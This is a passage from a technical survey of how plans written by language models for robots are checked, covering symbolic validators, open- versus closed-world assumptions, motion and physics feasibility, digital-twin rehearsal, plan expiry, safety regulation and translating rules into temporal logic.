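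The number of paths to check can double with each yes-or-no test, so ten tests in a row produce up to 1,024 paths. If two branches lead to the same state at the same point in the plan, the program can merge them and check the rest only once. If a plan can loop indefinitely, a program that simply follows each path may never finish, so a model checker is a better tool.

### Errors in the checker

A validator can have bugs too, and VAL did. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) constructed invalid plans that VAL accepted. In one case, an action required the fact `(P OA OB)` but the state contained only `(P O AOB)`. The arguments contain the same letters in the same order, and VAL treated the two different facts as the same. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that included an action with no preconditions, and it crashed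 on 111 competition problems.

Abdulaziz and Lammich responded by writing a validator with a machine-checked proof that it accepts exactly the valid plans for well-formed problems. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of VAL's code for the same job. Its core is recursive. An empty plan leads from a state only to that same state. A longer plan leads from state M to state N if M satisfies the first action's preconditions and the remaining actions lead from the updated state to N. The validator is also fast. In 23 of 27 competition domains, every run took under a tenth of a second, and the slowest run overall took about five seconds.

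The proof doesn't cover the part of the program that reads the files, and it can't show that the files describe the hospital correctly. The validator also supports only part of PDDL, which doesn't include durations or continuous change.

### A check in 250 lines

A team may not need PDDL for this. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a household-robot planner in which about 250 lines of hand-written Python check a language model's plan. The checker never calls a language model. It tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. The robot can pick only if it has found something and its gripper is empty. It can place only if it is holding something and has arrived at the right spot. It can put an object in a container only if the container is open. On a small computer suitable for a robot, the check takes a median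 of 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

Bui and colleagues tested the checker on 38 tasks in a household simulator, with plans from four language models. It blocked 206 actions that would have violated a precondition, and the system then rewrote the affected part of the plan. They measured the benefit by the share of steps the simulator accepted, which is information the checker has no access to. This share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that writes the whole plan at once. It rose by 1.6 to 8.1 points for three more elaborate planners, but none of those increases was statistically significant.

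The results were similar on a second benchmark, which uses its own scoring. Checking raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 percentage points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but lowered it by 1.5 points for one with 14 billion. It did not change how often plans achieved the right goal. The check therefore seems most useful with small models and simple planners, which make more of the mistakes it can catch.

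Bui and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn the rules from logs. Each log entry records the state, the action and whether the action succeeded. From these entries, the program works out which combination of facts must hold for each action to succeed. It recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulator and 13 of 16 in unfamiliar simulated houses. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, the learned rules scored 0.89 on data held back from training.

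This could save a lot of work when a team moves to a new robot, but the program can learn only from what is in the logs. If the robot never tried to pick something up with a full gripper, the logs contain no failure showing that the gripper must be empty, and the check will let bad plans through. The program might also mistake a coincidence for a rule. If every successful delivery happened in daylight, it might learn that deliveries need daylight and block good plans. Someone should therefore still read the learned rules before a robot depends on them.

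### Separating impossible plans from unsafe ones

A plan that breaks off halfway has no complete trace to test against safety constraints. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests plans in a fixed order: format, preconditions, safety constraints, and goal. The first test a plan fails determines its verdict, and only executable plans reach the safety test.

Xu and colleagues gave larger models 200 planning prompts, and the models had to answer without reasoning first:

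| Model | Format error | Broken precondition | Broken safety constraint | Missed goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 73.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 31.0% |

The safety column is low partly because most plans failed before the safety test, as with the untrained model that Fan and colleagues tested. Only 54 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 plans reached the safety test, and one failed it. For Claude Sonnet 5, 69 plans reached it and none failed. These are still good safety results. The success rates are probably a poor guide to what such models can do when they are allowed to reason.

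In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on plans for tasks without safety constraints and then tested it on tasks that had them. Of its 200 plans, 35 reached the goal, and 28 of those broke a constraint. Those 28 are 80% of the plans that reached the goal but only 14% of all plans, so the reported rate depends heavily on which plans are counted.

Xu and colleagues also used the verdicts to train small models. A format error scored −1, a broken precondition between −0.9 and −0.7, a broken safety constraint between −0.6 and −0.4, a missed goal between −0.3 and −0.1, and a success 1. This order suits training a model to pass the checks, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an impossible plan may do no harm while an executable one that breaks a safety constraint might. After training, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 70.5% to 76.0% of the prompts.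 Most failures were still broken preconditions.

### When the model is wrong

The main weakness of checking on paper is that the program compares the plan with a model of the world, which may be wrong or incomplete. A pass means every action is possible if the starting state is right and the action descriptions are complete. If a nurse has moved the blood sample to Ward 4 and the model hasn't been updated, Plan A still passes. If the laboratory door locks at six and the description of `go` doesn't mention locks, an evening run of Plan A passes too. The check can also reject a workable plan, for example if the model still lists a corridor as closed after it has reopened.

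As Bui and colleagues state it, SAGE's rule for picking requires that the robot has found something, but not that it has found the object it is about to pick. None of the five fields records whether an object exists. On a set of harder tasks, 94% of the steps in SAGE's plans met their preconditions, yet with one of the models, 53% of the steps named an object that was not on the list of visible ones. Some of those objects may have been hidden in a cupboard, but the checker can't distinguish them from objects that don't exist.

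Physical details cause similar trouble. Xu and colleagues tested their system on a real robot arm stacking blocks. A model that interprets images wrote the starting state and the goal, and only plans that passed the checks reached the arm. In 30 trials, 19 plans passed, but five of those failed on the robot because it placed a block imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach, and the action descriptions covered neither problem.

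### False, or just unknown?

A starting state never lists every fact, so a checker needs a rule for the ones left out. PDDL-style checkers usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats unlisted facts as false. This keeps descriptions short, because an engineer can list where the robot is and leave out all the places where it isn't.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the closed-world assumption, which treats unstated facts as false, is unsafe for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. If the robot's camera misses an object, a closed-world checker treats the object as absent. If nobody has recorded whether a stove works, the checker treats it as broken and rejects a plan to cook. The paper favors the open-world assumption, which treats unstated facts as unknown, so that the robot can ask about them.

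The stove plan needs a fact to be true, so treating the missing fact as false blocks the plan, which is inconvenient but cautious. Treating missing facts as false is more dangerous when a plan needs a fact to be false. If a precondition requires that a liquid is not flammable and nobody has recorded what the liquid is, the closed-world checker accepts the plan.

Wu and colleagues built a system called VIRF around an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. A program called a reasoner uses it to derive facts that nobody stated. In one example, a seven-step plan has a robot put a pot in a microwave and turn the microwave on. The scene description doesn't include the pot's material, but the ontology classifies pots as metal and a running microwave with metal inside as unsafe. The reasoner combines these facts and rejects the plan at the last step. A fixed list of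 preconditions would catch this only if someone had recorded the pot's material or written a rule about pots.

The open-world assumption has its own weakness, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The system rejects a state when it can prove that the state is unsafe, so if a rule is missing, it can accept a dangerous plan. Their example is a cat in a microwave, which the system would accept unless some rule covered living things. The open-world logic also did not, by itself, produce a warning about an object of unknown material in a running microwave, so they wrote a separate rule that looks for the value "unknown material".

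An engineer using PDDL can do much the same. The usual approach is to add facts about what the robot knows, along with sensing actions that make them true. Suppose that the hospital robot must not enter a blocked corridor:

| How the model treats the corridor | If nobody has looked at it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `go` requires `clear(main_corridor)` | "clear" counts as false | blocks a plan that may be good |
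| `go` requires `not blocked(main_corridor)` | "blocked" counts as false | passes a plan that may be bad |
| `go` requires `known_clear(main_corridor)`, which only looking can establish | "known clear" counts as false | blocks the plan until it includes a look |
| open-world check that asks about unknowns | the answer is unknown | asks a person or looks again |

With `known_clear`, the closed-world assumption gives the right answer, because if nobody has established that the corridor is clear, it isn't known to be clear. SAGE's record of what the robot has found works the same way. It starts empty, and a `Find` action has to fill it before the robot may pick anything up. But engineers have to predict which facts might be missing and add sensing actions for them. The plan also needs a branch for each possible sensing result, since nobody can know in advance what the robot will see.

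Either approach takes extra time or blocks some plans. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts, and the robot has a 95% chance of knowing each one, independently of the others. It will know all ten only about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, a careful checker has to block the plan, send the robot to look, or ask someone. Wu and colleagues concede that a robot that keeps asking for help would be annoying to use. They suggest that it first consult a better vision model or scan the object again, and ask a person only if that fails.

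Their experiments don't settle the dispute. On 210 kitchen tasks, VIRF's final plans contained no hazardous actions, and it achieved the goal in 77.3% of tasks. It wrongly rejected 20.2% of the safe tasks. The same language model without checks wrongly rejected 16.5%, though its plans were hazardous 11.9% of the time. When VIRF rejected plans without explaining why, wrong rejections rose to 33.0%. But these tests used scene descriptions that a person had corrected, so they did not test incomplete perception, and they included no PDDL checker for comparison. A separate test with damaged descriptions had only three scenarios. VIRF responded safely in all three, but in the one with an unidentified liquid, the description explicitly marked the liquid's composition as unknown.

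VIRF's reasoner is also much slower. It takes one to two seconds per step, though checking the steps in parallel brings a whole plan down to about three seconds. That delay is acceptable before a robot sets off, and it may be worthwhile in a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, where the reasoner can derive hazards that nobody listed. There is much less to derive for a hospital robot with three actions and a fixed map, so a few `known` facts about corridors and doors would probably provide most of the protection and take almost no computing time.

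## The feasibility check in space and motion

The only precondition of `go(main_corridor)` is a route on the map. Suppose a porter has parked a bed in the main corridor, leaving a gap of 0.7 metres, and the hospital robot is 0.8 metres wide. Plan A still meets every precondition, but the robot can't get past the bed. To catch this, a program needs the sizes and positions of objects, the robot's shape and how it moves.

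A narrow gap is one of several reasons a plan that looks sound can be impossible to carry out. The target may be beyond the arm's reach, or another object may block the gripper. An early step can also prevent a later one. If an arm picks up a tube by its lower end, it can't then push that end into a rack.

In cluttered spaces, these problems affect most actions. In *REAP*, Swoboda and Geffner (2026) simulated an arm that had to pick up a particular cylinder from a table. The planning rules allowed the arm to pick up any cylinder as long as its gripper was empty. In the starting positions of 300 problems, 80% of the actions these rules allowed were physically impossible, usually because another cylinder stood in front. The tables held 10 to 24 cylinders on a 40 by 28 centimetre surface, so the share of impossible actions should be much lower for a robot that mostly drives along corridors.

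Engineers can choose from several methods, listed here roughly from cheapest to most costly:

| Method | What goes in | What a pass shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability on a map | free space, robot's size | a wide enough route exists | arm movements, anything missing from the map |
| Inverse kinematics and collision tests | arm's dimensions and joint limits, target positions, nearby shapes | the robot fits in each position tested | the movement between positions |
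| Motion planning | the same, for every step in order | a collision-free path links the positions | forces, slipping, unstable objects |
| Physics simulation | also masses, friction and motor behaviour | the plan worked in the simulated runs | errors in those values |
| Virtual controller or digital twin | the actual commands and a model of the site | the control software can run them in that model | anything the model lacks |

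### Is there a route?

A common way to check a route is to treat the robot as a point and widen every obstacle by half the robot's width. Beside the bed, this takes 0.4 metres from each side of a 0.7-metre gap, so a search finds no way through. The robot also needs a margin for steering errors. With 0.05 metres on each side, it would need a gap of 0.9 metres.

With the main corridor closed, the isolation corridor is the only way to the laboratory. Plan A now fails the feasibility check, and Plan D passes it even though it breaks Rule 1. A system that switched to the first drivable route would carry the sample through the forbidden corridor.

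*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) checks plans against a map for an outdoor robot that receives vague missions such as "Communications are down, why?" A language model plans over a map of regions, with links that represent obstacle-free paths. A validator then applies three kinds of constraint. Syntax constraints require each action to have the right arguments. Reachability constraints require a path to the destination in the current map. Exploration constraints apply to destinations outside the mapped area, which the map can't yet contain a path to. For these, the validator searches outward for a drivable path until it reaches the destination or an obstacle, and the robot goes to the best point found. A plan can therefore pass the exploration check even though the robot may never reach the destination.

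Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues measured the validator's contribution by deleting random parts of the map and running the same mission with and without validation. Validation helped more as the map became less complete, because the language model, GPT-4, tended to invent connections between places. They averaged only four trials, and newer models may invent fewer connections. In their main simulations, SPINE completed 94.3% of missions. The failures came from a mission in which the robot found one damaged communication tower and stopped without inspecting the next. A reachability check can't detect that, because every place the robot visited was reachable.

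In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot using SPINE completed 12 of 14 missions that covered between 100 metres and about a kilometre. One mission failed because the robot lost contact with the server running the language model, and the other because leaves blown around its laser scanner ruined its position estimate. In two of the completed missions, a person had to take over briefly because the robot had failed to detect an obstacle.

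A validator that uses the robot's own map and sensors can't be expected to catch such faults. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) call the spatial constraints "contingent on perception" in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*. They had a drone map the roads for the ground robot. In two sets of flight data, 9 of 82 and 2 of 24 detected connections were false. If the ground robot tries a false connection and its controller can't find a way through in time, the system deletes the connection from the map and replans.

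### Can the robot get into position?

For a robot arm, the check starts with inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles that would put the gripper in a desired position. If no angles within the joints' limits would put it there, the target is out of reach. Otherwise, a collision test places a model of the arm at those angles and checks whether it overlaps itself or nearby objects.

*SHRIMP* (2026) applies similar tests to arm plans written by GPT-5.1. It calculates where the robot and the objects should be at each step, then checks that the gripper is within grasping range of the intended object. It also checks for collisions between arms and between the robot and objects. It can add steps that pull an arm back to keep the arms apart.

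*CoTAMP* (2026), a planner for two four-legged robots that move boxes, checks the robots' positions separately from the movements between them. It first places both robots in a model of the scene at the start and end of every step, and checks that all their feet have support, that nothing collides, and that both robots end at their goals. A plan could pass this check even if a robot had to go through a wall between two good positions, so CoTAMP also checks each motion when generating it. Because the first check has already fixed where each step starts and ends, the system can generate the motions for all steps in parallel.

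### Can it move from one position to the next?

A motion has to respect the robot's limits throughout. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) defines this condition for a robot R and a motion τ:

`CanPerform(R, τ) ⇔ at every time t in τ: (q, q̇, q̈) ∈ K_R and not SelfCollision(q)`

Here q, q̇ and q̈ are the joints' positions, speeds and accelerations, and K_R is the set of values the robot can achieve. A motion can use only reachable positions and still fail because it needs a joint to turn too fast. The formula covers only the robot itself, so a collision test must also cover its surroundings.

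A motion planner searches for a path that avoids collisions. Many planners try random joint positions, keep the collision-free ones and connect them until they link the start to the end. If the planner finds a path, the movement is possible in the model, but it can miss an existing path within the time limit, so this check can reject good plans. Because the positions are random, repeating the same check can also give a different answer. When Swoboda and Geffner repeated checks on their tabletop problems, about 1.2% of the verdicts changed. If that rate applied independently to each action in a ten-step plan, at least one verdict would change about 11% of the time. Repeating the check before acting on a rejection is therefore worthwhile.

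Geometric shortcuts also cause errors. In the tabletop problems, the program did not check whether a cylinder would hit anything as the arm carried it away, so it could accept a movement that causes a collision. For shelves, Swoboda and Geffner computed between 141 and 293 motions in advance and stored the spaces each one passes through. The program then only has to look up an action in a table to check it, but the table leaves out motions that weave between objects, so the program can reject a movement that would work.

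The steps also have to work together. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* explains that the robot needs grasps and positions that support the whole sequence, and that a failed search for a motion may mean changing the plan itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes two ways to combine language-model planning with geometric checks. In one, a language model writes the full sequence and a geometric planner then tests it. In the other, the language model suggests several next steps, and the system picks the one with the highest product of the language model's score and a geometric feasibility score, predicts the resulting state, and repeats. The second method avoids building a long plan on an impossible first step, but a step that scores well may still cause problems later in the plan.

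A motion planner's result can also improve the symbolic check. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a system that turns a failed movement into a new planning constraint, such as that a particular arm can't reach the knife in its holder. The next plan can avoid that action.

### What physics adds

Motion planners generally treat objects as rigid shapes that stay where the plan puts them. A physics simulator also computes gravity, contact and friction, so it can show a stack toppling or a tube slipping from the gripper. Astu and colleagues' flight-path check for drones also relies on a simulator.

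The simulator needs values that may be hard to obtain. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. One run with one guess about friction is therefore weak evidence of how a real tube will behave. Engineers can vary the uncertain values and run the plan many times, but even 20 successes in 20 independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the chosen values resemble the real ones.

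Swoboda and Geffner ran every solved block-stacking plan in simulation and required the arm to stay at least 2 millimetres from other objects. On a real robot, a 3-millimetre camera error could use up that margin. They tested only in simulation and supplied the object positions directly, so their results don't show how often the plans would work with a real camera and arm.

### Rehearsal on a virtual controller

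Factory robots run programs on a controller with its own language, joint limits and error messages. A virtual controller runs these programs on a simulated robot and can reveal faults that a general physics simulator would miss.

*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects a language model to RobotStudio, simulation software from the robot maker ABB. The system first checks the text of each program, then runs it on the virtual controller. If the run fails, the language model revises the program using information such as error-log entries, joint angles and object positions.

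In one test, a suction tool moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. When the boxes were 100 millimetres tall, the program released each one with the tool 40 millimetres above its top. When the boxes were 200 millimetres tall, the same offset put the tool 60 millimetres below the top, inside the box. The program was well formed and the arm could reach every target, but the box did not come off the tool. The system detected this by checking whether the box had separated and settled on the pallet after the suction switched off. Raising the offset from 40 to 140 millimetres fixed the fault.

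In a second test, the robot had to build two pyramids of 14 boxes each. It built the pyramid of shorter boxes on the first attempt. For the taller boxes, which went on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before the controller reported that a wrist joint was out of range. The program had been returning the arm to a stored position with that joint at about 112 degrees, which left it badly placed for a later movement. The corrected program first brought the joint close to zero, then let the controller choose a safer way back, and it placed all 14 boxes. Checking each placement separately could easily have missed this fault because it appeared only after several cycles.

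These cases show that a virtual controller can find faults that text checks miss, but not how often. Zhou and colleagues used one simulated work cell that people had set up in advance. A person decided when to run corrections and confirmed the final results. The tests did not cover welding, several robots working together, or the separate safety controller that factories rely on for emergency stops.

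### A rehearsal for Mars

A digital twin is a virtual replica of a particular machine. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used one for the Perseverance rover in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models planned two of the rover's drives. Rehearsing a drive on the twin is especially useful because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover around a problem as it happens.

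According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then produced a route with waypoints. Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through the digital twin and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

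The engineers also reviewed the routes, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, they adjusted the route because images from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly. A simulation based only on the orbital data could have missed the same detail. Neither account reports whether the digital twin found any faults, so we can't tell from the two successful drives how much that check contributed.

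### How long a pass lasts

Each of these checks applies to the scene as someone last observed or described it. If the porter parks the bed one minute after Plan A passes, the result is out of date.

When people know about changes in advance, a program can calculate when a plan will expire. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery robot that can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road. A train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot is ready to leave at 3:15, it should take the faster road. At 3:25 it should take the slower road, and at 3:35 it should wait for the train to pass. The right plan depends on when the robot is ready to leave, which may be unknown while the meal is still cooking.

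They represent such changes as safe intervals, periods during which the robot can be in a place or start an action. For a plan without waiting, the expiry time follows directly. If step i must begin before time eᵢ, and the earlier steps take d₁ to dᵢ₋₁, the robot must start the plan before the smallest value of:

`eᵢ − (d₁ + … + dᵢ₋₁)`

Suppose the main corridor closes for cleaning at 10:30 and the robot needs 4 minutes to reach Ward 3 and pick up the sample. It must leave the dock before 10:26. If the laboratory stops accepting samples at 10:40 and the robot would arrive 9 minutes after leaving the dock, the laboratory deadline alone would let it leave as late as 10:31. The corridor closure sets the earlier limit, so the plan's feasibility pass expires at 10:26.

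Thomas and colleagues assume that the planner knows all future changes, but nobody publishes a timetable for parked beds. For unexpected changes, the robot has to look again, and systems differ in when they do so:

- *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a system that plans and verifies a new route for each phase of a task. It checks the route only against a known obstacle, so the robot may still run into other physical limits.
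- *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) treats picking up and placing an object as one unit and updates the scene after each unit. New discoveries and failed actions can trigger a new plan.
- *EvoPlan* (2026) turns each action into waypoints on the current map and checks them just before the robot sets off. A monitor keeps watching during the movement and can report a blocked route.

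A robot that checks only its next action can find a problem too late. The hospital robot might discover the bed only after picking up the blood sample, and then have no permitted route to the laboratory. It should therefore check the rest of the plan before any step that is hard to undo, using the latest information, perhaps from a corridor camera or another robot.

Detecting objects again doesn't guarantee success either. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) reports simulated trials in which the target object moved by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was working. At 10 centimetres, detecting objects again raised the success rate by only 3.3 percentage points for hand-written plans and 1.3 for generated ones, and the second gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When the system could also retry and replan, generated plans succeeded in 107 of 150 trials.

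Every object the robot moves also makes the old map less accurate. Scaling Trusted Autonomy includes a system that predicts these changes, compares its predictions with new observations and updates its 3D scene before planning the next task. At a minimum, a robot should repeat the check when the plan's start is delayed past the expiry time, when an action fails, or when an object or the robot itself isn't where the plan predicted. A map search is usually quick enough to repeat before every movement. A full rehearsal on a virtual controller may take too long, so after a late change the robot may have to rely on the faster checks alone or wait until someone repeats the rehearsal.

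## Turning domain rules into conditions a program can test

Plan D, which carries the blood sample through the isolation corridor, can pass every check described so far, from the schema to the physics simulator. Only Rule 1 forbids it, and a program can't apply Rule 1 until someone writes it as a condition on the plan's trace. Deciding which rules this robot must obey in this building comes first and is often harder.

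### Where the rules come from

Safety standards are a natural place to start. ISO 12100 (2010) gives the general method for machinery. The manufacturer sets out how and where people will use the machine, identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. It then reduces the risk through design where possible, next through guards and protective devices, and last through warnings and instructions.

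Other standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, cover particular kinds of machine. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes explicit many functional-safety requirements that the old one only implied. These apply to the controls that people's safety depends on, such as an emergency stop. Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 covers the applications and work cells that other companies build around the robots.

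The hospital robot is closer to the scope of ISO 13482, which is being revised. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", but the new title refers to "service robots", according to *Robotics*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft in the approval phase. It covers professional and personal use, but not industrial or medical use, so the manufacturer would have to show that carrying blood samples isn't a medical use.

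The main European law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some documents still give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction listed by IBF Solutions. The regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", though Cristal Standards (2025) points out that it doesn't explicitly define the term in technical language. The control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its safety software must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. It is debatable whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its planner is a language model that doesn't learn after the sale.

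The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in a machine. According to the law firm Cooley, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) resolved this overlap in July 2026 by moving machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, where most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that although manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards until harmonised standards appear.

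Airspace and traffic rules are closer to conditions a program can test. In the EU's "open" category of drone flights, for example, a drone must normally stay within 120 metres of the ground, and a program can check a flight plan directly against that limit. Site procedures, such as the two hospital rules, are closer still because they cover particular places and tasks.

Most clauses of a safety standard concern the design of the machine, such as how reliably it stops, how hard it may press against a person, or what its manual has to include. Few concern a single plan, and none covers this hospital's isolation corridor, so someone has to derive the plan-level rules from a risk assessment. In the hospital, the hazard might be that the outside of a sample tube becomes contaminated and carries an infection to the laboratory. Keeping samples out of the isolation corridor is one way to reduce that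 risk, and it gives Rule 1. Another hospital might use sealed containers and allow the shortcut through the corridor, so it would need a different formula even if it followed the same standards.

Likewise, a program can check whether a plan meets the requirement about task and movement space only after someone has listed the permitted places and actions. Dantas and colleagues say that automatically extracting such rules from regulatory documents is still at an early stage, and that writing them by hand takes too much expert effort to scale to the number of places where people want to use these systems.

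### Six forms of rule

Most plan-level rules take one of a few forms, and the form largely determines the formula:

| Form | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbidden | never carry a sample through the isolation corridor | `G not (carrying and in_isolation_corridor)` |
| Required before an action | tighten a screw only if its thread matches the hole | `G (tightening implies thread_match)` |
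| Required order | align a screw before inserting it | `(not inserting) W aligned` |
| Deadline | get a sample to the laboratory within 30 minutes of pickup | `G (picked_up implies F[0,30] in_lab)` |
| Numeric limit | never exceed a torque of 0.6 newton metres | `G (torque <= 0.6)` |
| Rule with an exception | stay within 120 metres of the ground unless an exemption applies | `G (height <= 120 or exempt)` |

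The order rule needs a new operator, W, or "weak until". `p W q` means that p stays true until q becomes true, or to the end if q never does. The more common operator U, "until", also requires q to become true eventually. With U, the rule would reject a plan to sweep the floor because the robot never aligns a screw.

The deadline uses signal temporal logic (STL), which extends the notation with time intervals and numerical quantities. The interval `[0,30]` counts from pickup, not from the start of the plan. A program can test the deadline only if the trace includes times, so each action needs an estimated duration.

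Exceptions often have conditions of their own. Within 50 metres horizontally of an artificial obstacle taller than 105 metres, the EU drone rules allow a flight up to 15 metres above the obstacle if whoever is responsible for the obstacle requests it. A complete definition of `exempt` therefore has to cover the request, the horizontal distance and the new height limit. If it only tests whether a tall obstacle is nearby, exempt flights have no height limit.

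The screw examples come from *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, a position paper from Bosch (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026). In its design, the planner looks up the torque limit in a table by thread size and material. The limit of 0.6 newton metres is the entry for an M3 screw in a particular aluminium alloy. If an engineer copied that number into a formula, the rule would be correct for one product but might be wrong for the next.

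### The two hospital rules

Rule 1 translates easily, as the table shows, but its formula can only test what the trace records. In the hospital example, each corridor is a separate destination, so driving through one adds a state to the trace. If the robot instead had a single action that drove from Ward 3 to the laboratory and let the navigation software choose the corridor, no state would show the robot in either corridor, so every plan would pass Rule 1.

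Rule 2 is that a sample the robot picks up must end in the laboratory:

`G (carrying implies F sample_in_lab)`

Whenever the robot is carrying a sample, the sample must be in the laboratory at that moment or later. A plan that never picks anything up also correctly satisfies this condition.

Now suppose that a plan picks up the blood sample, puts it down in the main corridor, drives through the laboratory and returns to the dock. The plan is feasible and obviously breaks Rule 2. But the laboratory still holds some of yesterday's samples, and several plausible translations let the plan through:

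| Translation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `carrying implies F sample_in_lab` | pass | without G, the formula tests only the starting state, when the robot is carrying nothing |
| `F sample_in_lab`, where any sample counts | pass | yesterday's samples are already in the laboratory |
| `G (carrying implies F sample_in_lab)`, where any sample counts | pass | same reason |
| `G (carrying(s) implies F in_lab(s))`, for each sample s | fail | the blood sample never reaches the laboratory |

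The third translation has the same operators as the correct one, in the same order. The fault is in the meaning of `sample_in_lab`, which has to refer to the sample the robot is carrying. A reviewer who looked only at the formula could easily miss this.

An easy precaution is to write at least two plans for each rule, one that must pass and one that must fail, and run the formula on both. Running it on Plan A and the plan that abandons the sample would have exposed all three faulty translations of Rule 2.

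### How well language models translate

Writing these formulas takes training that few hospital managers have, so researchers have tried using language models. In their review, Dantas and colleagues find that leading models write syntactically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often don't match the meaning of the original sentence. They also give the much-quoted figure that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark.

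*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. Each model received an English description of a planning problem, along with the PDDL domain file, and had to write the problem file with the starting state and goal. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o got 24.8% right with no extra training, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 34.2% right after training on the task.

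Many different files can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues' program checks whether each answer is equivalent to a model answer instead of comparing their text. It turns both files into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether renaming the objects would make the graphs identical. For example, if the request is for a tower of three blocks and doesn't specify which ones, any three will do.

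A program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a problem that had a solution. By this test, however, about 70% of all its files were solvable but wrong. A planner given one of these would have returned a valid plan without any warning. Many errors came from the models adding object types to domains that don't use them, probably because published versions of those domains often do. Accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored types.

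These models are now more than two years old, and the test covered starting states and goals, not rules, so it doesn't show how often a current model would get Rule 2 wrong. But valid syntax and the existence of a solution are probably still weak evidence that a translation is correct.

Work on temporal logic shows more clearly where the errors are. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, separate the structure of a formula from its grounding, which means connecting each phrase to the right name in the robot's software. In their example, the request mentions a "bookbag" and "shipping", while the system's names are `backpack` and `loading_dock`. They scored translators once on structure alone and once with the grounding included:

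| Translator | Domain | Structure correct | Structure and grounding correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% |
| Lang2LTL | search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% |
| Lang2LTL | warehouse | 100% | 38.8% |
| GinSign | traffic lights | 100% | 98.3% |
| GinSign | search and rescue | 100% | 93.4% |
| GinSign | warehouse | 100% | 95.0% |

Lang2LTL, an earlier system, got every "always" and "eventually" right, but most of its formulas were unusable for the warehouse, where people refer to items in many different ways. GinSign does better by choosing the relation before the names that go with it. A small language model first picks the relation, such as `deliver`, from a list of four to seven. The system then removes all names of the wrong type and the same model picks from the rest, so it can't choose a place where the relation needs an item.

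GinSign's scores depend on training on similar examples. When English and colleagues left a domain out of its training, its F1 score for picking names in that domain (which penalizes both missed and mistaken matches) fell to between 61% and 73%. A hospital that is new to the system should expect scores closer to these.

### A translator that can decline

Other remedies try to reduce the number of errors. Dantas and colleagues describe systems that ask the user about ambiguous requirements or split a long requirement into simpler ones. Another system, SafeGate, starts from ready-made hazard templates. In the work Dantas and colleagues reviewed on open-ended tasks, no study got the rate of wrong meanings below 10%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, instead accept that a translator will make mistakes and add a second stage that can withhold a formula.

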